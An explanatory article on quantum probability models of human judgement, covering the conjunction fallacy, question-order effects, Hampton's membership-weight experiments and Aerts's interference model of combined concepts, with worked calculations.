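# Quantum probability models of human judgement: interference terms, membership weights and the evidence

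## What are quantum probability models of judgement?

Quantum probability models of judgement are mathematical models of how people estimate chances, answer questions and decide what belongs in a category. They use the probability rules that physicists developed for quantum theory, without any of the physics. The field, called quantum cognition, exists because people's judgements depart from ordinary probability theory in regular ways.

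The usual example is an imaginary woman called Linda. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described her to 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, cared a great deal about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The researchers asked the students which of two statements was more probable: that Linda works as a bank teller, or that she works as a bank teller and also takes part in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement cannot be more probable. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy.

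Some students may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist", in which case they made no mistake. This reading may account for part of the original 85%, but a large share of the error survives in versions written to prevent it. Tversky and Kahneman had 119 new students rate each statement on a nine-point scale, where there is less reason to read one statement as excluding the other, and 82% still rated the conjunction higher. The figure fell to 57% when the first statement was reworded to make plain that it covered both feminist and non-feminist bank tellers, and it was 56% when students chose which statement to bet on for a $10 prize. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on the rating scale. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles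 a bank teller. Rankings of the statements by resemblance and by probability correlated at 0.98.

### Three rules of classical probability

Classical probability means probability as the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov axiomatised it in the 1930s. An event is a set of possibilities, and the probabilities of two events add when their sets do not overlap. Three consequences matter for what follows:

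- A conjunction is at most as probable as each of its parts: P(A and B) ≤ P(A), and P(A and B) ≤ P(B).
- A disjunction is at least as probable as each of its parts: P(A or B) ≥ P(A), and P(A or B) ≥ P(B).
- The probability of B is the sum of its probabilities with A and without A: P(B) = P(A and B) + P(not A and B). This is the law of total probability.

Suppose 100 women fit the sketch of Linda. Sixty are feminists and five are bank tellers, and four of the five bank tellers are feminists. The feminist bank tellers (4) cannot outnumber the bank tellers (5). The women who are feminists, bank tellers or both (61) cannot be fewer than the feminists (60). And the five bank tellers are the four who are feminists plus the one who is not. These rules hold whatever the numbers are, and whether or not feminism and bank telling are related. They also hold for one-off events, where there is nothing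 to count and a probability is only a degree of belief.

People break the other two rules as well. In their review *Quantum Cognition*, Pothos and Busemeyer (2022) cite experiments in which people judged "Linda is a bank teller or a feminist" less probable than "Linda is a feminist", and others in which choices violated the law of total probability. They grant that such findings do not refute classical models of the mind, since more elaborate ones can accommodate them, but argue that the findings are awkward for anyone who pictures beliefs as sets.

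### Arrows in place of sets

Quantum probability uses lines and arrows in place of the sets used in classical probability. In *Can quantum probability provide a new direction for cognitive modeling?*, Pothos and Busemeyer (2013) introduce it with a hypothetical person who may or may not be happy and may or may not have a job. Two dimensions are enough to show how it works.

Suppose someone has heard a little about a stranger and must judge whether she is happy. A quantum probability model represents the possible answers as two lines that cross at a right angle, one for "happy" and one for "unhappy". An arrow of length 1 from the crossing point, called the state vector, represents everything the judge currently believes about the stranger. Its tip might lie 0.8 along the "happy" line and 0.6 along the "unhappy" line.

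The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that answer's line. The projection runs from the arrow's base to the point where a perpendicular from its tip meets the line. Here "happy" has probability 0.8² = 0.64 and "unhappy" has probability 0.6² = 0.36. These sum to 1 by Pythagoras' theorem, because the arrow has length 1 and the lines are perpendicular. The same is true for any other pair of perpendicular lines through the arrow's base. Gleason's theorem, proved in the 1950s, shows that in three or more dimensions, squaring the projection's length is the only way of assigning probabilities to a state's possible answers that satisfies the basic requirements of a probability.

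Full models use more dimensions and allow the coordinates to be complex numbers. An answer can then be represented by a plane or some larger flat region through the origin (a subspace) instead of a line. The whole space, with its lengths and angles, is called a Hilbert space. The probability of an answer is still the squared length of the state vector's projection onto that answer's subspace.

The arrow in the example lies on neither line. It is 0.8 times the "happy" direction plus 0.6 times the "unhappy" direction, and a state vector built by adding others in this way is called a superposition. A superposition is meant to represent a person who has not yet formed an answer, rather than one who has an answer that nobody else knows. Aerts and Sozzo (2015), in *Quantum Structure in Cognition, Origins, Developments, Successes and Expectations*, illustrate the difference with two survey questions.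 If 21 people in 100 say that they smoke, the figure 0.21 measures the pollster's ignorance, since each person was already a smoker or a non-smoker before being asked. If 31 in 100 say that they favour nuclear energy, some of them probably had no opinion until they were asked. Aerts and Sozzo hold that classical probability suits the first case and that the second kind of case may call for quantum probability.

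Answering a question changes the judge's state. If the answer is "happy", the new state vector is the projection onto the "happy" line, rescaled to length 1, so its coordinates are now 1 and 0. Physicists call this step collapse. If asked the same question again immediately, the judge will say "happy" with certainty. *From Quantum Cognition to Conceptuality Interpretation I* (Aerts, Sassoli de Bianchi and Sozzo, 2024) gives the everyday example of a child who says she is not hungry, says yes to some chocolate, and then says she is hungry when asked again. The example illustrates well how the offer changed her state, but it is weak evidence for a quantum model because a classical model can also let a question change the person who answers it. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (Tull and Ozawa, 2026) makes this point against much of the field.

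### When the order of two questions matters

The second question is whether the stranger has a job. Its two answers have their own pair of perpendicular lines on the same sheet, rotated relative to the first pair. The smaller the angle between the "employed" and "happy" lines, the more closely the judge connects the two. This example uses 45° to keep the arithmetic short. The state vector lies about 8° from the "employed" line, so if the job question comes first, the probability of "employed" is 0.98.

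Take the employment question first. With probability 0.98 the judge says "employed", and the state vector moves onto that line. From there "happy" and "unhappy" are both 45° away, so each now has probability 0.5, and the sequence "employed, then happy" has probability 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49. With happiness first, the judge says "happy" with probability 0.64, the state vector moves onto the "happy" line, and "employed" follows with probability 0.5. The same two answers now have a joint probability of 0.32. The full set looks like this:

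| Pair of answers | Employment asked first | Happiness asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Employed, happy | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Employed, unhappy | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Unemployed, happy | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Unemployed, unhappy | 0.01 | 0.18 |

Questions that behave like this are called incompatible. The result depends on the order in which their projections are applied, so no single table of joint probabilities covers both orders. A judge who is certain about one question must be uncertain about the other. For example, a judge who has just settled on "happy" is fifty-fifty about the job. This uncertainty has the same mathematical source as Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in physics.

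The example violates two classical rules of probability. The probability of answering "happy" is 0.64 when the happiness question is asked alone, but 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.50 when it follows the employment question. The law of total probability requires these figures to be equal, and the 0.14 difference between them is the interference term. The sequence "employed, then unhappy" also has probability 0.49, while "unhappy" alone has only 0.36. Quantum models of the Linda problem use this pattern, in which a sequence of two answers is more probable than one of them alone. The result is consistent within the model because "and" has a different meaning there. Incompatible questions have no joint event "A and B", so the model assigns a probability only to "A and then B", where the first answer changes the state from which the judge answers the second question.

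Other pairs of questions are compatible, and their answers follow the classical rules. Representing such a pair takes more than two dimensions. For happiness and employment, the model has four mutually perpendicular directions, one for each combination of happy or unhappy with employed or unemployed, and the answer "happy" is the plane that contains the two happy directions. Projecting the arrow first onto "happy" and then onto "employed" leaves the part along the happy-and-employed direction, and so does projecting in the opposite order. The squares of the arrow's four coordinates form an ordinary joint distribution. The 2022 review gives a plausible example of a compatible pair: whether Linda is a feminist and whether she has black hair, since thinking about her hair is unlikely to change anyone's view of her politics. If all the questions are compatible with one another, the model gives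 classical probabilities throughout.

The modeller decides which pairs of questions are incompatible, and Pothos and Busemeyer said in 2013 that this decision should come before the data. Their rule of thumb is to ask whether settling one question would interfere with thinking about the other. They suggest that people treat questions as incompatible when they are not used to considering the answers together and cannot form a single thought that covers both, as perhaps with feminists and bank tellers. This rule is sensible but leaves room for judgement, and the modeller must also choose the angles, the starting state and the number of dimensions. *Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum* (2026), a review of quantum effects in living things, names this flexibility as a main weakness of the approach, because a flexible model can fit existing data without making distinctive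 predictions. It would give more weight to predictions registered in advance and checked against new data.

### No claim about the brain

A quantum model of judgement describes the answers people give. It does not require quantum physics to play any special part in the brain; the claim that it does is a separate and much disputed hypothesis. Pothos, Trueblood and colleagues, in *An overview of the quantum cognition research programme*, assume "a fully classical brain" whose neurons somehow produce quantum-like patterns at the level of judgement, and Tull and Ozawa add that the underlying system could be something like a neural network. Even if the models predicted judgements perfectly, that would not be evidence of quantum states in neurons.

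### Brussels and Indiana

The idea of applying quantum concepts to the mind is about as old as quantum theory. Niels Bohr, one of the theory's founders, thought it could help explain human knowledge, though he never built a model. According to Pothos and Busemeyer, he had taken the notion of incompatibility from the psychologist William James. Most people in the field date its start to Aerts and Aerts (1995), *Applications of quantum statistics in psychological studies of decision processes*. They argued that classical probability cannot account for the observer's influence and instead used a model that covers cases between the classical and the quantum. They published the paper in the first issue of a new journal, where they hoped for unusually open-minded reviewers, and the field took another ten years to start growing.

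Diederik Aerts leads a group in Brussels that came to psychology from the foundations of physics. Psychologists had found in 1981 that people rate a guppy as a very typical pet fish, but not as a typical pet or a typical fish, and this puzzle led the group to study concepts. The group's later work deals with how people combine concepts and what they count as members of the combined concept.

The other line of work concerns estimates of probability, decisions and answers to questions asked in sequence. Its best-known researchers are Jerome Busemeyer at Indiana University and Emmanuel Pothos at City University London. *Quantum dynamics of human decision-making* (Busemeyer, Wang and Townsend, 2006), an early landmark, compares two models of a person making a decision. In the standard one, a Markov model, she is in exactly one state of preference at each moment and jumps from one to the next,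 even if nobody can observe which one. In the quantum model, she is spread over many states until she chooses, and different routes to the same choice can reinforce each other or cancel out. Applications to data became more common after a special issue of the *Journal of Mathematical Psychology* in 2009.

The two groups use the same mathematics but disagree about what the state vector represents. Busemeyer and Pothos take it to be a person's state of mind, while the Brussels group takes it to be the concept itself, with the people in the experiment acting as the measuring apparatus. Aerts and colleagues concede that the difference is "to some extent just a matter of philosophy", but say it had a practical result. If "fruits" and "vegetables" are each a vector, the obvious candidate for "fruits or vegetables" is their superposition, and they doubt they would have thought of this if they had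 considered only states of belief.

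## Which membership judgements break the rules of classical probability?

The Brussels group's main data come from experiments that psychologists ran in the 1980s, when they were arguing about what concepts are. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues had proposed that a concept such as "bird" has no strict definition. Instead, people compare a thing with a prototype, a kind of ideal bird, and the closer the match, the better an example it is. Robins match well and penguins badly. This prototype theory worked for single concepts but did not explain how two concepts combine.

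### The pet-fish problem

Many of the theory's supporters turned to fuzzy-set theory, which Lotfi Zadeh had published in 1965. A thing can belong to a fuzzy set to any degree from 0 to 1, whereas it is either in an ordinary set or out of it. Zadeh's minimum rule for "and" takes the smaller of the two degrees, and his maximum rule for "or" takes the larger. If a guppy is a pet to degree 0.7 and a fish to degree 0.3, then it is a pet fish to degree 0.3 and "a pet or a fish" to degree 0.7. Zadeh also offered an alternative rule for "and", which multiplies the degrees and gives 0.21 here, and one for "or", which adds them, subtracts their product and gives 0.79.

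In 1981, Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith objected to these rules with the guppy puzzle. A guppy is more typical as a pet fish than as a pet or as a fish. James Hampton points out in *The combination of prototype concepts* that none of Zadeh's rules for "and" allows this, because none gives a combination a higher degree of membership than its parts.

Smith and Osherson, in *Conceptual Combination and Fuzzy Set Theory*, admitted a year later that the case so far rested on their own intuitions, so they tested it. They showed pictures of 48 objects to three groups of 20 people, who rated them on a ten-point scale. One group rated how well each picture illustrated an adjective such as "brown", another how good an example it was of a noun such as "apple", and the third how good an example it was of the combination. For pictures like that of a brown apple, where the adjective counts against the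 noun, the average ratings were 6.93 for the adjective, 3.54 for the noun and 8.52 for the combination. The minimum rule predicts 3.54 for the combination. The average of the adjective and noun ratings is also too low, as is the larger of the two.

But these are ratings of typicality, and they break no rule of probability. A penguin is completely a bird, even though it is a poor example of one. Likewise, a guppy can be completely a pet and completely a fish while being an odd example of each. People would break a rule only if they accepted that a guppy is a pet fish but denied that it is a pet. Finding out whether people make judgements like this required asking them about membership.

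### Hampton's experiments on "and" and "or"

Hampton did so in two papers of 1988, one about conjunctions and one about disjunctions. (Anyone who looks them up should beware of the labels. Aerts (2008), in *Quantum Structure in Cognition*, calls the conjunction paper 1988a and the disjunction paper 1988b, while Hampton, in *Conceptual Combinations and Fuzzy Logic*, does the reverse.)

In both papers, people rated each item listed under a category name from −3 to +3. A positive number meant that the item belonged to the category, and a negative number meant that it did not. The size of the number recorded typicality, so +3 meant a very typical member and −3 meant something quite unrelated. People who could not decide gave 0.

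The conjunctions were phrases such as "sports which are also games", which seem to mean only the overlap of the two categories. In one experiment, 36 people judged whether each of 43 recreational activities was a sport and whether it was a game, then judged the conjunction four weeks later. They accepted 54% of the activities they had called sports but not games, and 25% of those they had called games but not sports. For example, most of the people who had called chess a game but not a sport later accepted it as a sport which is a game. They rejected only 11% of the activities they had called both. Another experiment used six pairs of categories, including pets and birds, and weapons and tools, with 16 items for each pair and a week between sessions.

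People overextend a conjunction when they rate an item higher as a member of "A and B" than as a member of one of the two categories alone. One mundane explanation is that people like to say yes about as often as no, and stretch a narrow category to do so. Hampton tested this by giving some people a second list with plenty of clear members of the conjunction, so that they could say yes often without stretching the category. This made very little difference to how much they overextended.

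Hampton (1988) studied disjunctions in *Disjunction of natural concepts*, with 40 Stanford undergraduates as participants. The study used eight pairs of related categories, such as hobbies and games, fruits and vegetables, and pets and farmyard animals, with 24 items for each pair. The students first judged the items' membership in each category separately. A week later they judged the same items under the combined heading, for example "hobbies or games".

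A student who has called something a hobby ought to accept it as "a hobby or a game". Yet when judging "or" categories like this, the students rejected 5% of the items they had placed in both categories and 17% of those they had placed in just one. They also accepted 23% of those they had placed in neither. Most of the inconsistently rejected items were doubtful members of one category and clearly outside the other. A husky in a sled team, for instance, had an average rating of +0.80 as a pet, −1.70 as a farmyard animal and −0.02 as "a pet or a farmyard animal", which is almost exactly on the border.

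### Could people simply have changed their minds?

People can forget an answer within a week, and someone who changes their mind about a borderline item can give inconsistent answers without being illogical. Hampton therefore calculated how many inconsistent answers a perfectly logical but forgetful person would give.

In this chance model, someone asked about "hobbies or games" judges again whether the item is a hobby and whether it is a game, and says yes if either answer is yes. For each category, the person repeats last week's answer with probability *u*. Otherwise they decide afresh, and their chance of saying yes equals the proportion of people who said yes when they first judged that item in that category.

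Suppose half of people accept an item as a hobby, half accept it as a game, and *u* is 0.5. Someone who said yes to both last week will now leave the item out only if they fail to repeat both answers and then decide no both times, which has a probability of 0.5² × 0.5², or about 0.06. Someone who said yes to just one category leaves it out with probability 0.19, and someone who said no to both lets it in with probability 0.44. So a logical person can be inconsistent quite often if the items are doubtful enough.

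Earlier studies had suggested that 0.5 was a reasonable value for *u*. Over all the items in the experiment it gives these predictions:

| Answers a week earlier | Inconsistent answer to "A or B" | Observed | Chance model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | No | 5% | 1% |
| Yes to one | No | 17% | 8% |
| No to both | Yes | 23% | 27% |

The students left out far more items than the model predicts and let in rather fewer. Changing *u* does not make the model fit. A higher value, meaning better memory, can lower the 27% to 23%, but it also lowers the first two predictions, which are already too low. Even with *u* at zero, when everyone decides everything afresh, the students left out considerably more items than the model predicts. Changes of mind alone may therefore explain the 23%, but not the 5% or the 17%.

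Conjunctions allow a neater test, which does not depend on *u*. Chater, Lyon and Myers (1990), in *Why Are Conjunctive Categories Overextended?*, proved that forgetting and changes of mind produce as many overextensions as errors in the opposite direction, where someone places an item in both categories and then leaves it out of the conjunction. Suppose logical people call an item both a sport and a game 25% of the time. Random changes of mind do not alter that figure from one week to the next, so for every person who drops the item from the conjunction, another must, on average, add it.

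Chater and colleagues then repeated one of Hampton's experiments with eight students in Edinburgh. Overextensions made up 15.6% of the responses and the opposite error 2.9%, and all eight students leaned the same way. Eight is a small number, but three further experiments with new students pointed in the same direction:

- Sixteen students answered only yes or no, in case rating typicality had blurred their ideas of membership. Those who judged conjunctions in the second week made 12.0% overextensions and 3.1% opposite errors. A control group judged the single categories again, and the researchers combined their answers by the rules of logic. This gave 5.4% and 4.2%, close to the equal split that the proof predicts.
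- Another group could choose between "both", "just a vehicle", "just a machine" and "neither". Nobody now had to accept a conjunction merely to show that an item was half right. The figures were 10.0% and 3.4%.
- With three categories, such as food, plant and flavouring, 12 students who judged all three together made 117 overextensions. Twelve who judged two together and one separately made 53, and 12 who judged each separately made 34. The opposite errors showed no such rise.

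All of these experiments used words, and a word can bring different things to mind at different times. "Chess" might suggest a game at home when the question is about games and a world championship when it is about sports. Hampton (1996), in *Conjunctions of Visually Based Categories*, avoided this problem by using pictures. He showed 48 students 29 shapes, ranging from an A to an H and from blue to green, and 29 cartoon faces, ranging from happy to sad and from intelligent to stupid. The students sorted the shapes by colour and by letter, and then answered a question such as "Is this a blue H?" They made 163 overextensions and 46 opposite errors with the shapes, and 239 overextensions and 51 opposite errors with the faces. Overall, they placed 25% of the pictures in both single categories but 37% in the conjunction.

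Guessing does not explain these results either. About three quarters of the pictures lay outside the conjunction, so students who guessed every time would make about three overextensions for each opposite error. The actual ratios were 3.5 for the letters and 4.7 for the faces. Guessers would also accept many clearly wrong pictures, but the overextensions for colour, letter and happiness clustered near the border between the categories. Those for intelligence did not, probably because the students disagreed about what an intelligent face looks like.

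### From ratings to membership weights

The experiments described so far compare people's answers with their own earlier answers. The quantum models in the next sections use figures for whole groups, and for disjunctions these come from a second experiment in Hampton's paper. He divided 40 students at City University London into four groups of ten. One group judged whether items belonged to the first category of each pair, another judged whether they belonged to the second, and the remaining two judged whether they belonged to the disjunction, with the two category names in opposite orders. The pairs and most of the items were the same as before. The order of the names made little difference, so Hampton pooled the last two groups.

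The membership weight of an item, μ(A), is the number of positive ratings divided by the number of nonzero ratings. If six of ten people give an almond a positive rating, two give it a negative rating and two give it 0, its weight is 6/8 = 0.75. A rating of +1 counts as much as +3, so the weight doesn't measure typicality. With ten raters, one person's answer shifts the weight by about 0.1.

No student in this experiment judged both a single category and a disjunction, so none could contradict themselves. But the groups came from the same population. If everyone in it treats "or" logically, the weights must obey the rules of classical probability, apart from sampling error, just as the numbers of feminists and bank tellers did among the hundred women in the Linda example.

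Aerts worked out exactly when they do. Three weights are classical if a single probability space can contain one event with probability μ(A) and another with probability μ(B), such that the overlap of the two events has probability μ(A and B). For a disjunction, their union must have probability μ(A or B). The conditions are short:

- For "and": μ(A and B) is no larger than μ(A) or μ(B), and μ(A) + μ(B) − μ(A and B) ≤ 1.
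- For "or": μ(A or B) is no smaller than μ(A) or μ(B), and μ(A or B) ≤ μ(A) + μ(B).

The first part of each condition rules out overextension and underextension. The second part is less obvious. If 90% of people accept an item as a tool and 80% accept it as a weapon, at least 70% must accept it as both, because only 10% reject it as a tool and 20% reject it as a weapon. A weight of 0.6 for "tool and weapon" would therefore break the rule, even though it is lower than both 0.9 and 0.8.

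These conditions are sufficient as well as necessary. The three weights determine the shares of people who place the item in both categories, in A only, in B only and in neither. For a conjunction, the share who choose both is μ(A and B), the share who choose only A is μ(A) − μ(A and B), the share who choose only B is μ(B) − μ(A and B), and the rest choose neither. For a disjunction, the share who choose neither is 1 − μ(A or B), and the share who choose both is μ(A) + μ(B) − μ(A or B). The four shares always sum to 1, so they form an ordinary probability distribution, and the weights are classical, if and only if none of the shares is negative.

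Three of Hampton's items fail in different ways. A cuckoo has a weight of 1 as a bird, 0.575 as a pet and 0.842 as "bird and pet". An ashtray has 0.7 as a house furnishing, 0.3 as furniture and 0.25 for the disjunction. An almond has 0.2 as a fruit, 0.1 as a vegetable and 0.425 as "fruit or vegetable" (Hampton printed 0.42). The shares that these weights imply are:

| Category in which people place the item | Cuckoo (A = bird, B = pet) | Ashtray (A = house furnishing, B = furniture) | Almond (A = fruit, B = vegetable) |
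|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.842 | 0.75 | −0.125 |
| A only | 0.158 | −0.05 | 0.325 |
| B only | −0.267 | −0.45 | 0.225 |
| Neither | 0.267 | 0.75 | 0.575 |

The cuckoo is overextended because more people call it a bird and a pet than call it a pet. The ashtray is underextended because its weight for the disjunction is lower than its weight for either category. The almond is neither, since its weight for the disjunction is higher than its weight for each category, but it still breaks the classical rules because the disjunction weight is higher than the other two added together. If 20% of people call an almond a fruit and 10% call it a vegetable, at most 30% can call it one or the other, and only if nobody calls it both.

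Membership weights can break a fuzzy-set rule without breaking classical probability. The minimum rule gives the highest weight that classical probability allows for "and", and the maximum rule gives the lowest that it allows for "or". A tomato had a weight of 0.7 as a fruit, 0.7 as a vegetable and 1.0 as "fruit or vegetable". These weights break the maximum rule, but they fit classical probability if 40% of people think a tomato is both, 30% think it is only a fruit and 30% only a vegetable.

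Hampton listed 21 items whose weight for the disjunction was at least 0.2 above the larger of the two single weights, and noted that for 14 of them it also exceeded the sum of the two. So Aerts is not quite right, for disjunctions, to present failures like the almond's as a type that Hampton and others had not explicitly identified. Aerts added the corresponding condition for conjunctions, which only a few items break, and the proof that no other kind of failure is possible.

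The conditions assume that a category means the same thing in a combination as it does alone, which Hampton doubted. He thought, for example, that hearing "household appliance" next to "kitchen utensil" narrows people's idea of an appliance. An electric toothbrush had a weight of 0.8 as a household appliance and 0 as a kitchen utensil, but only 0.55 for the disjunction.

Underextension was the more common failure in this experiment. For six of the eight pairs, the average weight for the disjunction was below the maximum rule's prediction. For "fruits or vegetables", the average was well above it, and this pair supplied nine of the 14 items whose weight for the disjunction exceeded the sum of their weights for the two categories. The mushroom was the most extreme: nobody called it a fruit and half called it a vegetable, but 90% accepted it as a fruit or a vegetable.

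## What does the interference term do in a model of combined concepts?

In Hampton's data a pencil eraser has a membership weight of 0.4 as an instrument and 0.7 as a tool. Classical probability therefore requires a weight of at least 0.7 for "instruments or tools", but the observed weight was 0.45. Aerts (2007) reproduced figures like these in *Quantum Interference and Superposition in Cognition* with a model based on the double-slit experiment in physics.

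### Two slits and one screen

A source fires electrons one at a time at a plate with two narrow slits, and a screen behind the plate records where each one lands. An electron that gets through has one probability of hitting a given spot when only slit A is open, and another when only slit B is open. When both are open, the probability is above the average of these two at some spots and below it at others, so the hits build up into bands. If electrons behaved like tiny bullets, half of them would come through each slit, and the probability would equal the average at every spot.

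Quantum theory accounts for the bands by treating each open slit as the source of a wave. Waves that arrive in step reinforce each other, and waves that arrive crest to trough cancel out. A complex number represents both the size and the timing of a wave. It can be pictured as an arrow on a sheet of paper, with the length showing the size and the direction, called the phase, showing the timing. Ordinary positive numbers point right and negative numbers point left. Adding two complex numbers means placing their arrows tip to tail.

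Suppose each slit on its own gives a spot a probability of 0.04, so each arrow has length 0.2. With both slits open, the electron is in a superposition. To find the probability, we add the arrows, divide the sum by √2 to keep the total probability at 1, and square the length of the result. Arrows that point the same way give (0.4/√2)² = 0.08. Arrows that point in opposite directions give 0, and arrows at right angles give 0.04, the same as for bullets.

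In Aerts's analogy, the slits are two concepts, the spot on the screen is an item, and a hit is a person's decision that the item is a member. Opening both slits corresponds to the combination "A or B". Aerts represented this combination as a superposition because physicists use one to describe an electron that can come through one slit or the other, though the choice doesn't follow from any psychological finding.

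### From two state vectors to one formula

The state vectors |A⟩ and |B⟩, written in physicists' bracket notation, stand for "instruments" and "tools". The model assumes that the two vectors are perpendicular, but something can still be both an instrument and a tool. In the earlier example of the happy stranger, perpendicular lines stood for answers that exclude each other. Here the answers that exclude each other are "member" and "not a member". Each answer has its own subspace, and a concept's vector can lie partly in both. The projection M turns a vector into its shadow on the "member" subspace, and the squared length of that shadow is the membership weight.

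The derivation also needs the inner product ⟨A|B⟩, a complex number that measures how much two vectors overlap. It is 0 for perpendicular vectors, and the inner product of a vector with itself is its squared length. ⟨A|M|B⟩ is the overlap between the two shadows, so ⟨A|M|A⟩ = μ(A) and ⟨B|M|B⟩ = μ(B). The rest takes four steps:

1. The state for "A or B" is (|A⟩ + |B⟩)/√2. By Pythagoras, the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length √2, so the division restores length 1.
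2. Its membership weight is the squared length of its shadow: μ(A or B) = ½(⟨A| + ⟨B|) M (|A⟩ + |B⟩).
3. Multiplying out gives ½(⟨A|M|A⟩ + ⟨B|M|B⟩ + ⟨A|M|B⟩ + ⟨B|M|A⟩). The first two terms are μ(A) and μ(B).
4. The last two terms are mirror images, with equal lengths and opposite phases. Their vertical parts cancel when added, which leaves twice the horizontal part. Mathematicians call the horizontal part of a complex number its real part, written Re.

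The result is

μ(A or B) = ½(μ(A) + μ(B)) + Re⟨A|M|B⟩.

The last term is the interference term. In the example of the happy stranger, it was the change an earlier question made to the probability of "happy". Here it is the weight for the combination minus the average of the two single weights. Both arise because the model adds vectors and then squares the length of the sum.

Without interference, the model gives the average of the two membership weights. For the pencil eraser this is 0.55, whereas the minimum rule gives 0.4 and the maximum rule gives 0.7. The average is the figure for bullets, and it does not correspond to a logical use of "or". People would produce it if half of them read "instruments or tools" as "instruments" and the other half as "tools", which would not require quantum theory to explain.

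The average of two unequal weights is always below the larger one, so the model produces underextension even without interference. The eraser's weight is 0.25 below the maximum rule's prediction. Averaging accounts for 0.15 of this and interference for 0.10. For a field mouse, averaging accounts for the whole shortfall, because its weight for "pets or farmyard animals" is 0.4, exactly the average of its weights as a pet (0.1) and as a farmyard animal (0.7).

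### The pencil eraser in three dimensions

Aerts's model of the eraser has three coordinates. The first two span the "member" plane and the third is the "not a member" direction:

|A⟩ = (0.6325, 0, 0.7746)

|B⟩ = e^(iφ) × (0.6708, 0.5, −0.5477)

The factor e^(iφ) is a complex number of length 1 and phase φ. Multiplying by it turns each coordinate of |B⟩ through the angle φ and leaves its length alone. The vectors meet the model's requirements:

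- The weights are right, since 0.6325² = 0.4 and 0.6708² + 0.5² = 0.7.
- The vectors are perpendicular, since 0.6325 × 0.6708 and 0.7746 × 0.5477 are both 0.424 and enter the inner product with opposite signs.
- The shadows have an overlap of length 0.424 and phase φ, so the interference term is 0.424 × cos φ.

The observed weight of 0.45 is 0.10 below the average, so cos φ must be −0.10/0.424 = −0.236, and φ is 103.6°. In a plane with one line for each answer, the weights of two perpendicular state vectors always sum to 1. The eraser's weights sum to 1.1, so the third dimension is necessary.

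Aerts calculated the angle from the observed weight, so the model did not predict 0.45. A cake tin has the same single weights as the eraser, 0.4 as a household appliance and 0.7 as a kitchen utensil, but its weight for the disjunction is 0.95 rather than 0.45. No formula that uses only the two single weights can give both results. Aerts's model accounts for the difference entirely through the angle, which is 19.5° for the cake tin. Because the model does not fix the angle in advance, it may fit such figures without explaining them.

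### How large can the term be?

The assumption that |A⟩ and |B⟩ are perpendicular limits the size of the interference term. The overlap of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The projections of |A⟩ and |B⟩ onto the "member" subspace have lengths √μ(A) and √μ(B), so their overlap is at most √(μ(A)μ(B)). Similarly, the overlap of their projections onto the "not a member" subspace is at most √((1−μ(A))(1−μ(B))).

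These two overlaps sum to the overlap of the full vectors, which is zero, so they are equal in size and opposite in sign. Neither can therefore exceed the smaller of the two limits. Interference subtracts from "not a member" the same amount that it adds to "member".

For the eraser the limits are √0.28 = 0.529 and √0.18 = 0.424. The smaller one applies, so by varying φ the model could have matched any observed weight from 0.55 − 0.424 = 0.126 to 0.55 + 0.424 = 0.974. Classical probability allows only 0.7 to 1. The same calculation for some of Hampton's other items gives:

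| Item | μ(A) | μ(B) | Average | Interference term | Observed μ(A or B) | Range of the model | Classical range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pencil eraser | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 | −0.10 | 0.45 | 0.126 to 0.974 | 0.7 to 1 |
| Cake tin | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 | +0.40 | 0.95 | 0.126 to 0.974 | 0.7 to 1 |
| Field mouse | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.135 to 0.665 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Sunglasses | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.017 to 0.583 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
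| Tomato | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | +0.30 | 1.00 | 0.4 to 1 | 0.7 to 1 |

The model usually allows a wide range of weights for a combined concept, but not every weight. For the field mouse, this range does not overlap the classical range, so the model would have failed if people had judged the mouse logically. The range shrinks to a single point when an item's weight in either concept is 0 or 1. For example, an apple has a weight of 1 as a fruit and 0 as a vegetable, so the model gives it 0.5 for "fruits or vegetables", but the observed weight is 1. This failure led Aerts (2007) to enlarge the model in *General Quantum Modeling of Combining Concepts*.

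### Why complex numbers?

With ordinary real numbers, φ could only be 0° or 180°, so the factor e^(iφ) could only be 1 or −1. The three-dimensional model would then give the eraser a weight of either 0.974 or 0.126. Complex numbers also allow weights between these two values.

Aerts, Gabora and Sozzo (2012), in *Concepts and Their Dynamics*, make the stronger claim that the deviations Hampton measured are directly due to complex numbers. Their main illustration uses a single pair of state vectors for all 24 of Hampton's "fruits or vegetables" items, whereas in the three-dimensional model the vectors for "fruits" and "vegetables" change from item to item. Aerts and colleagues worked with the probability that someone would pick a given item from the list as a good example of the concept. Nobody had made such choices, so the researchers estimated the probabilities from Hampton's ratings.

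A mushroom has a probability of 0.014 for "fruits" and 0.055 for "vegetables". These average 0.034, but its probability for "fruits or vegetables" is higher, at 0.060. An elderberry's probability for the combined concept is 0.048, lower than its average of 0.065. The 24 probabilities for each concept sum to 1, so the gains and losses cancel out over the whole list, as they do over the bands on the physicist's screen.

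Aerts and colleagues drew these results as light shining through two holes. Apple sits at the brightest point behind the "fruits" hole, and broccoli at the one behind the "vegetables" hole. With both holes open, the drawing shows fringes much like those in an optics textbook. The drawing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the data determine the phase only at the 24 points where the items lie, and the researchers chose a smooth formula to fill in everything between them.

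They also state that no space with real coordinates can reproduce this pattern. That is true if each item has only one dimension, because every phase must then be 0° or 180°. But a complex number is a pair of real numbers, its horizontal and vertical parts, so a model with twice as many real coordinates can give exactly the same weights. For the eraser, the first coordinate of |B⟩ becomes the pair (−0.158, 0.652) and that of |A⟩ becomes (0.6325, 0). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives −0.10, the same interference term. Complex numbers make the model more compact, but it can produce the deviations without them.

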